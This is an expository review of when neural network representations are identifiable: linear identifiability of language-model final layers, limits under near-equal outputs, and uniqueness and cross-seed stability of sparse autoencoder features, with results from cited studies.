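Symmetries of the weights relate networks that share an architecture. But two models can also produce the same outputs with different numbers of layers or entirely different internal computations. To compare such models, we can ignore the weights and ask what the outputs alone determine about the vectors that produced them. The results are more encouraging than those for data without outputs, where researchers first studied the problem.

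### Hidden factors and the data alone

Suppose a few independent factors $s$, such as an object's position and colour, generate each image $x$ in a collection through a function $x = F(s)$. Recovering the factors from the images is called independent component analysis (ICA). If $F$ is linear and the factors aren't Gaussian, the data determine the factors up to order and scale. If $F$ is unrestricted, however, there are always infinitely many solutions, as Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998) proved in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*.

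*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) describes the construction used in the proof. For any two observed variables $x_1$ and $x_2$, there is a function $g(x_1,x_2)$ that is independent of $x_1$. One choice is the percentile of $x_2$ among all cases with the same $x_1$. For continuous data, this percentile is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the value of $x_1$, and together with $x_1$ it determines $x_2$. So $x_1$ and $g$ are independent and reproduce the data perfectly. If $x_1$ is the brightness of one pixel, that brightness can be mistaken for a hidden factor, and so can the brightness of any other pixel.

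Knowing the distribution of the factors isn't enough to identify them. For example, we can start with two independent factors, each uniform between 0 and 1. If we convert each to a standard Gaussian, rotate the pair by 45 degrees, and convert back, the new pair is again independent and uniform, but each member depends on both original factors. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that such a mixing exists for any set of two or more independent factors with a density.

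They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image data sets with known factors, using six methods, six settings per method and 50 seeds per setting. The seed and the setting seemed to matter more than the method. They found no reliable way to pick out the good models without looking at the true factors, so someone who trained a single model and got cleanly separated factors might just have had a lucky seed.

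More evidence can solve the problem, as a third toss did for the bag of coins. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka (2023) review versions of nonlinear ICA that are identifiable because they use the time order of the data or an additional observed variable.

### From equal probabilities to a linear map

A next-token predictor supplies evidence of another kind, since anyone can read off the probability it gives to every token. Let $f(x)$ be the model's final vector for the text $x$, just before the output layer, and let $g(y)$ be the output vector for token $y$. Both have $M$ coordinates. The model's probabilities are

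$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y')\big)}.$$

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove that these probabilities nearly determine $f$. Suppose that a second model, with vectors $f'$ and $g'$ of the same width, gives the same probabilities for every text. Pick a reference token $y_0$. Dividing the probability of $y$ by that of $y_0$ cancels the sum in the denominator, and taking logarithms leaves

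$$\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y_0\mid x)} = \big(g(y)-g(y_0)\big)^\top f(x) = \big(g'(y)-g'(y_0)\big)^\top f'(x).$$

Each token $y$ thus gives one linear equation connecting $f(x)$ and $f'(x)$. Now take $M$ tokens and put their difference vectors $g(y_i)-g(y_0)$ into the columns of a matrix $L$, and those of the second model into $L'$. The $M$ equations become

$$L^\top f(x) = L'^\top f'(x).$$

If $L'$ and $L$ are invertible,

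$$f'(x) = A f(x), \qquad A = (L'^\top)^{-1}L^\top.$$

The matrix $A$ does not depend on $x$, so the same linear map works for every text. If the final vectors span the whole space, the differences between output vectors must be multiplied by $(A^\top)^{-1}$, which cancels $A$ in every dot product.

The requirement that $L$ and $L'$ be invertible is called the diversity condition. It requires at least $M+1$ tokens, and language models easily have that many. The smallest GPT-2, for example, has 768 coordinates and about 50,000 tokens. An image classifier with ten classes and 512 coordinates can't satisfy the condition, because ten output vectors have at most nine independent differences.

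The theorem relates two learned representations to each other. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) distinguishes this from recovering the true factors behind the data. Two models' representations can match up to a linear map even if neither recovers those factors.

### Orthogonal directions that become nearly parallel

Suppose that the first model has two coordinates, the first marking French text and the second marking polite text. The second model applies

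$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 0 & 0.1\end{pmatrix},$$

which turns $(a,b)$ into $(a+b,\;0.1b)$. The French direction stays at $(1,0)$, but the polite direction moves from $(0,1)$ to $(1,0.1)$. The angle between them shrinks from 90 degrees to under 6, and their cosine rises from 0 to 0.995. To keep the probabilities the same, the second model changes the output vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ to $(1,-10)$ and $(0,10)$. Their dot products with $(a+b,\;0.1b)$ are $a$ and $b$, exactly as before.

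A linear probe, a linear classifier trained on a model's activations, can work equally well on both models. If $w^\top f(x)+c$ separates polite from rude text in the first model, using $w'=(A^\top)^{-1}w$ and the same $c$ gives the same scores in the second. But the second probe needs a weight of 10 instead of 1, so a probe trained with a penalty on large weights could do worse on the second model.

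The effect of ablation also depends on the angle. Removing the French direction from an activation usually means setting the activation's component along that direction to zero. For a polite French passage with $a=b=1$, this lowers the French score from 1 to 0 in the first model. In the second model, it changes the activation from $(2, 0.1)$ to $(0, 0.1)$, which lowers the French score from 1 to $-1$. The same experiment can therefore have effects of different sizes on two models with identical outputs.

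The table lists which properties of the final vectors must survive.

| Property | Any invertible linear map | Rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the best linear probe | Survives | Survives |
| Dimension of a subspace | Survives | Survives |
| Two directions being exactly parallel | Survives | Survives |
| Cosine similarity, including orthogonality | Can change | Survives |
| Relative distances between inputs | Can change | Survives |
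| Sparsity of the coordinates | Can change | Can change |
| Meaning of an individual axis | Can change | Can change |

*Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) describes a property that even a rotation can change. Raju split the coordinates of a representation into random halves and measured how well the two halves agreed on which inputs were far apart. Rotating the representation onto its principal axes cut the agreement from 0.903 to nearly zero, although a standard similarity measure that ignores rotations still gave a perfect score of 1.

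Applying $A$ can turn a vector with one nonzero coordinate, such as $(0,1)$, into one with two. But if each activation is a sparse sum of dictionary vectors, $f = Dz$, then $Af = (AD)z$, so the same sparse coefficients work with the transformed dictionary $AD$. An SAE might not find that dictionary, though. In the example, replacing $(1,0.1)$ with $(1,0)$ adds a squared error of only 0.01, so an SAE with too few latents could easily merge "French" and "polite" into one. The conditions under which sparsity picks out individual directions are a separate question.

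The theorem allows any invertible $A$ because it treats $f$ as an arbitrary function, but an architecture can restrict $A$ further. If both models end with RMSNorm and we move its gains into the output matrix, as in the previous section, every final vector has length $\sqrt{M}$ in both models. $A$ must therefore preserve the length of every final vector that some text produces. Each such vector gives one linear equation for the entries of $A^\top A$, and $M(M+1)/2$ sufficiently varied vectors force $A^\top A = I$. For $M = 512$, that takes about 131,000 vectors, which is not much text. $A$ is then a rotation, possibly with a reflection, so cosines between final vectors would be the same in both models, as long as the models' outputs are exactly equal.

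### Models of different widths

Roeder and colleagues' proof requires the two models to have the same width. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) drops both this requirement and the diversity condition. Any part of $f(x)$ perpendicular to all the differences between output vectors adds the same amount to every token's score, so it cancels out of the probabilities. For example, suppose $f(x)$ has three coordinates but the output differences all lie in the plane of the first two. The third coordinate could be zero, the length of the text or the square of the first coordinate, and no probability would change. A model with only two coordinates could have the same outputs.

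Marconato and colleagues prove that two models have the same outputs exactly when an invertible linear map relates the parts of their vectors that affect the probabilities. These parts therefore have the same dimension, called the effective complexity, even if the models' widths differ. The rest of each vector is unconstrained and can differ nonlinearly between the models.

They then ask which linear properties of one model must hold in the other. Their main example starts with a text $s$ and appends a query $q$, such as "Is the text written in English?" The model represents the query linearly if there are a fixed matrix $B_q$ and vector $c_q$ such that, for every text,

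$$f(s\,q) = B_q f(s) + c_q,$$

at least in the directions that matter for the answer. A linear probe on $f(s)$ can then predict how the model would divide its probability between "yes" and "no" if someone asked. Marconato and colleagues prove that either all models with the same outputs have this property or none do, provided that it involves only the parts of the vectors that affect the probabilities.

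A well-known regularity in word vectors shows why such a result is possible. The difference between the output vectors of "easy" and "easiest" is often parallel to the difference between those of "lucky" and "luckiest". Within the part that affects the probabilities, the two differences are parallel exactly when some nonzero constant $\beta$ satisfies

$$\log\frac{p(\text{easy}\mid s)}{p(\text{easiest}\mid s)} = \beta\,\log\frac{p(\text{lucky}\mid s)}{p(\text{luckiest}\mid s)}$$

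for every text $s$. This equation mentions only probabilities, so models with the same probabilities can't disagree about it.

In the part of a model's vectors that doesn't affect its outputs, two differences can be parallel in one model but not in an equivalent one. Yet researchers regularly see parallel differences when they plot the directions in which a model's vectors vary most. Large distortions in that part would dominate such plots and hide the pattern. Marconato and colleagues therefore infer that the distortions are small in real models, either because the diversity condition holds or because training favours some equivalent models over others.

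### Earlier layers

These theorems don't cover anything before the final vector. An earlier layer could distort its activations in any invertible way, linear or not, and a sufficiently flexible next layer could undo the distortion, leaving the output unchanged. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) describes the identifiability of intermediate layers as still an open problem. Most SAE features and attention heads that researchers interpret are in those layers.

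Roeder and colleagues compared the last layer and three earlier ones in four GPT-2 models of different sizes, on about 2,000 sentences. They used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the linear combinations of one model's coordinates that correlate most strongly with combinations of the other's. A mean correlation of 1 indicates an exact linear relation. The last layers were much more alike than the earlier layers. This fits the theorem but hardly tests it, because the four models have different widths and don't give the same probabilities. The last layer might also be the most similar because it is closest to the predictions that all four models learned to make.

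### Nearly equal outputs

Two separately trained models never have exactly equal outputs, so the theorem matters in practice only if models with nearly equal outputs have representations that are nearly linearly related. The usual measure of how close the outputs are is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p'(y)}$, averaged over texts. Nielsen and colleagues proved in 2025 that this divergence can be as small as you like while the representations stay far from any linear relation.

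In their construction, the first model gives each label an output vector of length $\rho$ and points each input's vector towards its label's vector. The second model shuffles the directions among the labels and moves the inputs' vectors to match. In a plane, this changes the order of the labels around the circle, but an invertible linear map can only preserve or reverse that order. As $\rho$ grows, both models give almost all the probability to the right label, so their outputs converge. Raising $\rho$ from 3 to 18 cut the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation never exceeded 0.001.

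This is because KL divergence gives almost no weight to unlikely tokens, but the derivation of $A$ uses log ratios for likely and unlikely tokens alike. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and the other gives it one in a billion, the token adds less than 0.00001 to the divergence, but its log ratio to a common token differs by 6.9 between the models.

Nielsen and colleagues found a similar shuffle in image classifiers with two-dimensional final vectors, trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. In one training run the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another between the cars and the horses. The test losses were almost the same (1.19 and 1.18), and the mean canonical correlation was 0.55. However, the KL divergence between the two classifiers was about 1.1, so their outputs were not nearly equal even though they performed about equally well. In a separate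 experiment on synthetic data, wider networks learned more similar representations.

A different measure of closeness does give a guarantee. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compare the models' logits, the scores $f(x)^\top g(y)$ before they become probabilities, after centring them to average zero over the tokens. If $d^2$ is the mean squared distance between the two models' logit vectors, then

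$$\text{mean CCA} \ge 1 - \frac{d^2}{M\mu_M},$$

where $\mu_M$ is the $M$-th largest eigenvalue of the covariance of one model's logits. The guarantee is weak if the logits barely vary in some direction.

If neither model ever gives a token a probability below some $\tau$, KL divergence does limit $d^2$, but the bound is the KL divergence multiplied by $4(\log\tau)^2/\tau$. With $\tau = 10^{-10}$, this factor is about $2\times10^{13}$, so even a KL divergence of one millionth would allow a squared distance of about 20 million.

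The same paper shows what a probe can lose. It trained a "teacher" model on images of 33 kinds of bird, labelled by kind and by an attribute such as crest colour. It then trained "student" models to imitate the teacher's predictions of the bird's kind.

| Model | Accuracy on kind of bird | Accuracy of linear probe for attribute | Mean CCA with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
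| Student trained on KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student trained on squared logit differences | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| Student trained on absolute logit differences | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

Chance for the attribute is 0.03, so the KL student lost nearly all information about it while naming the birds slightly better than its teacher. The students trained on logits also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence, so the comparison doesn't hold closeness to the teacher fixed. Still, it shows that a student can match its teacher's accuracy without preserving what a probe found in the teacher. Nielsen and colleagues have not tried the experiment on language models.

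### How close language models get across seeds

If every language model fitted the distribution of its training text perfectly, all of them would have the same outputs. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured how far real models are from this. They compared five seeds of each of five Pythia model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, by computing the KL divergence between seeds on 4,662 tokens of text at many points in training.

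For about the first 16 steps, all the models gave nearly uniform probabilities and hardly changed. They converged sharply until about step 256, as they learned how common each token is and mostly ignored the context. They then diverged until about step 2,000, as they began to use context in different ways. After that, the larger models slowly converged again, while the smallest ended training about as far apart as they had started.

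Every model kept getting better at predicting text while the models diverged. This is possible because they had started out making nearly the same errors, then reduced those errors in different ways. The last change of direction coincided with an improvement in the models' use of earlier text. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that this improvement may stabilise training, but the timing alone can't establish that.

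Agreement varied widely between tokens, which the averages obscure. Models trained from different seeds agreed well when the next token was common or a function word such as "the". They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and when the next token was rare, they ended training further apart than they started. MultiBERT, a second family of models, also diverged and then slowly converged again, but its saved checkpoints begin too late to show the first two phases.

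So these models don't meet the theorem's condition of equal outputs, and even where their outputs are close in KL divergence, that guarantees little. Still, McCann found that rotating the activations of nine Pythia-70M models made them similar enough for one SAE to reconstruct them all fairly well, including in layers the theorem doesn't cover. Something besides the outputs must be making the models alike, and Nielsen and colleagues suggest in their 2026 paper that it could be the way networks learn early in training.

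## When a sparse dictionary is unique

A language model's outputs reveal little about its earlier layers, where most SAE latents come from, so any guarantee that those latents are unique has to come from the activations. Suppose every activation is a weighted sum of true feature vectors, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the features and $z$ holds their strengths. If $z$ is unrestricted, $D$ is no more unique than the weights of a linear autoencoder, since $x = (DM)(M^{-1}z)$ for any invertible matrix $M$. But $M^{-1}z$ usually has many more nonzero entries than $z$, so limiting how many features can be active at once excludes nearly all of these alternatives.

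Suppose exactly two features are active in each passage. Activations for French legal passages lie in the plane spanned by the French and legal vectors, and activations for polite French passages lie in the plane spanned by the French and polite vectors. The two planes meet along the French direction. A dictionary with "French plus legal" in place of "French" would need three vectors to represent a polite French passage, because it would have to subtract the legal vector from the mixture and add the polite vector.

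This works only if the features occur in varied combinations. If the French and legal features always occurred together, the activations would determine the plane they span but not their two directions within it. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) therefore assumes that, for each feature, some pair of activations shares only that feature.

### The spark condition

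The activations also can't determine the features if two different sparse codes produce the same activation. Song and colleagues rule this out with the spark condition. A dictionary satisfies it at sparsity $k$ if, for any two codes $z$ and $z'$ with at most $k$ nonzero entries each,

$$Dz = Dz' \implies z = z'.$$

The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of vectors. Every activation has at most one $k$-sparse code exactly when the spark is greater than $2k$. If some $2k$ vectors are dependent, a weighted sum of them is zero with weights that are not all zero, and moving half of the terms to the other side gives two different $k$-sparse codes for the same activation. The spark is one more than the Kruskal rank used in the theory of mixtures.

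Any $d+1$ vectors in $d$ dimensions are dependent, so $k$ can be at most $d/2$. Random vectors almost surely satisfy the condition up to this limit, so in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, nearly every dictionary satisfies it for $k = 64$.

The uniqueness theorem, which Song and colleagues adapt from earlier work on dictionary learning, concerns two dictionaries of $n$ vectors that both satisfy the condition. It guarantees that there is a set of

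$$k\binom{n}{k}^2$$

sparse codes with the following property. If both dictionaries reproduce the resulting activations exactly, using at most $k$ vectors for each, they are the same up to reordering and rescaling.

The formula comes from a counting argument. Among $k\binom{n}{k}$ activations that all use the same $k$ features, at least $k$ must share a combination of vectors in any alternative dictionary, because that dictionary has only $\binom{n}{k}$ combinations of $k$ vectors. If those $k$ activations are linearly independent, the alternative combination spans the same subspace as the true one. Repeating this for all $\binom{n}{k}$ combinations of features gives the total number of activations in the formula. The intersections of these subspaces then give the individual feature directions.

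For 16 features with three active at a time, the formula gives $3 \times 560^2 = 940{,}800$ activations. For 16,384 features with 64 active at a time, it gives about $10^{363}$, more than anyone could collect.

The theorem's number of activations is sufficient but not necessary. Song and colleagues generated 50,000 activations, about 5% of that number, in eight dimensions from 16 random features, with three active at a time. TopK SAEs recovered the dictionary with a mean cosine similarity of 0.97 after Hungarian matching. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty reached only 0.63, close to the score of about 0.6 expected from two random dictionaries in so few dimensions.

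A more serious limitation is that the theorem assumes perfect reconstruction. Two vectors one degree apart satisfy the spark condition for $k=1$, but replacing one with the other changes an activation by less than 2%. An SAE that leaves a tenth of the variance unexplained could easily confuse them. A stronger condition, the restricted isometry property, requires that for some small $\delta$ and every sufficiently sparse $z$,

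$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2 \le \|Dz\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\|z\|^2.$$

This condition, applied to the difference between two codes, means that clearly different codes produce clearly different activations. Nelson and colleagues require it only for combinations of features that occur in the data. They prove that, if the data is varied enough, two SAEs with low reconstruction error on almost every activation have nearly the same dictionaries and codes, up to order and sign. The remaining differences shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does.

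A stable dictionary provably does not guarantee stable codes. For some dictionaries, given any encoder, there is another that reconstructs the activations equally well but sometimes activates different latents. Two runs could therefore learn the same decoder vectors but identify different features in the same passage.

### Dictionaries of the wrong size

The theorem compares dictionaries of equal size, but nobody knows how many features a language model has. Song and colleagues tested the effect of guessing this number wrong, using synthetic data with eight active features per activation.

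| True features | SAE latents | Match with true features | Match between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

With twice as many latents as features, the SAEs recovered the true features but were less consistent with each other. Song and colleagues explain that several latents can match one feature well, and different runs end up with different sets. Surplus components in a mixture model can similarly duplicate a true one.

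The two scores in the first row also average over different latents. The match with the truth includes only the 80 latents paired with a true feature, while the match between runs includes all 160. If those 80 latents had an average match of 0.95 between runs and the other 80 had an average of 0.59, the overall average would be 0.77. So low agreement between wide SAEs doesn't by itself mean that the true features are unstable.

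With too few latents, both scores fall because the SAE cannot represent most of the features. Even these lower scores may overstate what it learned. A version of this experiment in 20 dimensions gave scores of 0.74 and 0.62, but random dictionaries of the same sizes would score roughly 0.67 and 0.53.

More common features also take up more of the limited number of latents. Song and colleagues divided the 800 features into ten equal groups and made some groups more common than others. Each activation contained active features from only one group. The number of latents for a group with frequency $p$ was roughly proportional to $p^{1.4}$, so a group twice as common received about 2.6 times as many. In one run, the most common group was ten times as frequent as the rarest, and the curve fitted to that run gives them about 36 and fewer than two of the 80 latents, respectively.

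A single SAE can therefore have too many latents for common features and too few for rare ones. In a larger simulation with 400,000 features, latents that fired more often matched better between runs. This relationship was weak in SAEs with 80 or 160 latents and much stronger in those with 10,000, probably because the larger SAEs had room for more of the moderately common features.

The researcher must also choose $k$. In another of Song and colleagues' experiments, with eight features active at a time, recovery was best at $k=8$. It fell sharply for smaller $k$ and more slowly for larger $k$. The uniqueness theorem can't explain this peak because the activations had only eight dimensions. Any eight independent vectors can reconstruct any activation in that space, so the spark condition fails for every dictionary.

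### Features that share a plane

A dictionary of the right size can still fail the spark condition if some of its features lie in a low-dimensional subspace. Any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent, so a dictionary with three features in one plane has a spark of at most 3, which is too low for any $k$ above 1.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* tests this case with 100 synthetic features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of them point in generic directions, and the other 20 lie in one plane. Each activation is the sum of eight features, each with strength 1. Across seeds, TopK SAEs recovered the 80 generic features almost perfectly. The latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time at a cosine threshold of 0.7, although the subspace they spanned was much more similar between runs than expected by chance. When several of the 20 features are active together,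 their sum is a point in the plane, and any two independent vectors in the plane can produce it.

However, a quarter is surprisingly low. If a run had 20 latents spread around the plane, almost any direction in the plane would match one of them at this loose threshold. So the unstable latents probably bunch together or point partly out of the plane.

The SAEs also didn't use all the information the activations contain about these 20 features. About a third of the activations include exactly one of the 20, so the paper takes activations with a single active unstable latent, subtracts the contributions of all the other latents, and clusters what remains. The cluster centres matched the true features substantially better than the SAE's decoder vectors did. The method requires knowing how many such features there are, so it isn't a practical remedy, but it shows that SAEs can miss directions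 that can be at least partly recovered from the data.

In other cases there may be no individual directions to find. If a model represented the day of the week as a position on a circle, the feature would be the whole plane of the circle. An SAE could cover the circle with several latents, and those latents might cover it equally well if they were all rotated by the same angle. According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Bhalla and colleagues argued in 2026 that concepts with several dimensions can have multiple valid SAE bases, so disagreement between seeds is to be expected. A claim about the plane could then be reproducible even if no claim about a single latent was. The synthetic model shows that shared subspaces are enough to cause instability, but not that they cause all the instability in real models.

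### What a one-pass encoder misses

Even with the right dictionary, an SAE has to find the right code for each activation. The best code solves

$$\min_z \|x - Dz\|^2 \quad \text{with at most } k \text{ nonzero entries in } z,$$

which generally requires a search. An SAE's encoder instead multiplies the activation by a matrix once and keeps the largest results.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three feature vectors at 120 degrees to each other in a plane, with true strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The three vectors add up to zero, so subtracting 0.3 from every strength leaves the activation unchanged, and no method can recover this shared 0.3 from the activation alone. A search could still find the code $(0.4, 0.2, 0)$, which reconstructs the activation exactly. An encoder that uses the decoder vectors as its own weights returns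 $(0.3, 0, 0)$.

No choice of encoder weights can return the right strengths for every pair of active features. Each encoder vector would need a dot product of 1 with its own decoder vector and 0 with all the others, which would make $W_{\mathrm{enc}}D$ the $n \times n$ identity matrix. This is impossible because the rank of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}D$ can't exceed $d$, and $d$ is smaller than $n$.

Song and colleagues explain the success of TopK SAEs partly through the spark condition. They prove that a dictionary satisfies this condition if the encoder recovers every $k$-sparse code from its activation, and they argue that training encourages such recovery. But for $k \ge 2$, no one-pass encoder with more latents than dimensions can recover every code, and even random dictionaries satisfy the condition. This weakens that part of their explanation, so the success of the TopK SAEs needs another one.

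Cui and colleagues prove that SAEs recover the true features when these are so sparse that hardly any activation contains more than one. The best solution is then unique if the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features. However, they also assume that no two feature vectors have a positive cosine. At most $2d$ vectors in $d$ dimensions can satisfy this, so the result doesn't cover dictionaries as large as researchers usually train.

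Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, measured how much the encoder loses. They generated 768-dimensional activations, each with about 60 active features, and trained SAEs on them. They then kept each dictionary fixed while searching for a better code for every activation. In the table, dictionary recovery is the mean cosine similarity between the learned features and their matched true features, and code recovery is the mean correlation between the latents and the true feature strengths.

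| SAE | True features | Dictionary recovery | Code recovery with encoder | Code recovery with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| ReLU | 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| ReLU | 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| ReLU | 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| TopK | 6,144 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| TopK | 9,216 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| TopK | 12,288 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

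The search removed most of the error in the codes when the dictionary was good but hardly helped when it was poor. With 12,288 features, the TopK dictionary was barely better than the chance level of about 0.14. ReLU SAEs did better than TopK SAEs on the larger dictionaries, while Song and colleagues found the opposite in eight dimensions, so neither type is better on all data.

Nelson and colleagues found a similar gap between how well runs agree on the dictionary and how well they agree on which latents are active. Their synthetic data had 4,096 features whose strengths could be positive or negative. A TopK SAE that allowed negative latents learned a stable dictionary, with a mean cosine of 0.935 between runs, but the active latents of two runs on the same input had an average Jaccard index of only 0.49. When a search algorithm computed the codes from the same dictionaries, the index rose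 to 0.91. An ordinary TopK SAE had a cosine of only 0.61 between runs, probably because it needs two latents for each feature that can take either sign and had only 4,096.

Poor codes can also make the dictionary worse, because training uses them to update the decoder vectors. Choi and colleagues tested 16 combinations of dictionary size and feature frequency, and the existing SAEs did worst when the dictionary was large and some features were much more common than others. Their own method, which replaces the encoder with a search throughout training, recovered the dictionary almost perfectly in all 16. The activations therefore contained enough information to find the features, and the existing SAEs failed because of how they were trained.

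Across these settings and methods, agreement between runs correlated with recovery of the ground truth, at 0.90 for dictionaries and 0.99 for codes. Agreement is therefore a useful check on real models, where the true features are unknown. It is still indirect evidence, since Song and colleagues' wide SAEs matched the ground truth much better than they matched each other.

### Whether more data would bring agreement

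If some disagreement comes from having too few activations, training on more should reduce it. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem of this kind for two SAEs, one trained on a full sample of activations and the other on a fixed random fraction of it. As the sample grows, the probability that their matched encoder or decoder vectors differ by more than any given amount goes to zero.

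In the proof, the average loss on either sample approaches the loss on the whole distribution as the amount of data grows. The proof assumes that training gets ever closer to the lowest loss on its sample, so both SAEs approach solutions that are optimal for the whole distribution. It also assumes that all such optimal solutions have the same features up to order, so the two SAEs approach each other.

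The last assumption is identifiability itself, the property in question. It fails if an SAE has spare latents that can duplicate different features without increasing the loss, or if the features in a shared plane have several equally good bases. More data would then bring each run closer to an optimal solution, but not necessarily the same one. The assumption about training is also doubtful, because Choi and colleagues' SAEs failed to recover dictionaries that another method found in the same data.

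Ghosh and colleagues say that the theorem depends on these conditions and that more data alone doesn't guarantee the same features. In their experiments on language models, SAEs trained on larger samples were closer to one trained on 500 million tokens. This suggests that too little data caused some of the disagreement, but it doesn't show that more data would remove the rest.

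## Do sparse autoencoder features recur across seeds?

A real language model's true features are unknown, so researchers can't score its SAEs against them as they can with synthetic data. But they can keep the model fixed, retrain the SAE from a new seed, and see which latents recur.

### Two seeds, then nine

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M. Both SAEs saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their starting weights differed. Under a strict rule that applies the 0.7 threshold to both the encoder and decoder matchings, they shared 42% of their latents. Under the same rule, SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

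The similarities formed two groups. The average cosine similarity was 0.72 when the two matchings agreed on a partner and 0.33 when they disagreed. The exact threshold therefore probably matters less than it would if the similarities were evenly spread.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on the same MLP. On average, about 35% of the latents in one SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of a match in each run, only about 1% would have no match in any of the eight, so latents must differ a lot in how often they recur. The share found in only one SAE fell slowly as the number of seeds grew, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that falls to zero. But nine seeds are too few to establish that the share levels off above zero, because a latent that recurs in 10% of runs still has a 43% chance of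 being absent from all eight other runs.

Paulo and Belrose originally called latents without a counterpart "orphans" and tested whether they were noise. A language model wrote an explanation of each latent from text that activated it, then used the explanation to guess which of 200 other passages would activate it. Latents that recurred in more runs had better explanations on average, but many orphans also scored well. One orphan fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the model's guesses from its explanation were right 86.5% of the time. The latent matched to it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and fired on short strings of characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose picked this pair for its contrast, so it isn't typical, but it shows that one SAE can miss an interpretable feature that another finds in the same activations.

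### Ninety-six seeds

With only a few reruns, it is hard to tell a latent that never recurs from one that recurs occasionally. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* used 96 TopK SAEs, trained on layer 7 of GPT-2's residual stream with 16,384 latents, $k=64$ and a billion tokens each. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. By the paper's definitions, 52% of latents were stable (found in at least 95% of reruns) and 10% were unstable (found in at most 5%). Another table gives 45% and 8% for the same layer and width, so these shares are uncertain by several percentage points.

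This is much more recurrence than Paulo and Belrose found. The choice of model and width doesn't explain the gap, because the same paper reports 57% stable and 10% unstable latents for SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 7 of a Pythia-160M model. One likely reason is that this paper compares only decoder vectors, while Paulo and Belrose also require the encoder vectors to match. The two papers also train SAEs on different activations, one using the residual stream and the other an MLP's output.

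In GPT-2, stable and unstable latents responded to different kinds of text. Automatic explanations of unstable latents mostly described the surface form of words, such as "Tor" at the start of a word. Explanations of stable latents more often described phrases or grammar, such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of explanations for unstable latents and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable latents and 32% for stable ones. Given only the explanations, GPT-5 sorted 100 latents into the two groups with 88% accuracy.

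Stable latents also contributed more to the SAE's reconstruction. Removing a random set of them reduced the explained variance much more than removing four times as many unstable latents, and it did much more damage to GPT-2's next-token predictions when the reconstruction replaced the original activations. The fourfold ratio was meant to compensate for the unstable latents' lower firing rate. It overcompensated, since unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, so removing the unstable group eliminated about 1.6 times as many activations.

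The unstable latents still follow a pattern. A simple linear classifier could predict from a latent's decoder vector whether it was unstable, and it worked almost as well on SAEs from other seeds. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.7, while calling every latent unstable would score at most about 0.2. So there are regions of activation space where SAEs from different seeds consistently learn different directions.

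The paper's title refers to a stronger claim, that the unstable latents of different runs span the same subspace. For each run, the experiment found the few dimensions that best captured the unstable latents, and these captured the unstable latents of other runs nearly as well. However, the shared subspace is large, with an effective rank (a count of dimensions that gives weak ones less weight) of about 500 out of 768, compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable latents. Any fixed subspace of 500 dimensions would contain about 65% of a random vector's squared length. Two SAEs could also share such a broad region just because the activations vary more in some directions than in others. The result is consistent with SAEs learning different bases for the same small subspaces, but stronger evidence would be a small group of latents that spans the same plane in different runs even though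 the individual latents point in different directions.

### Frequency, depth and width

Common features generally recur more reliably than rare ones. Song and colleagues report an average PW-MCC of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language models, but the values vary widely. On layer 8 of Pythia-160M, they sorted matched pairs of latents from SAEs with 16,384 latents by how often they fired.

| Activations per million tokens | Number of latents | Mean cosine between matched latents |
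|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
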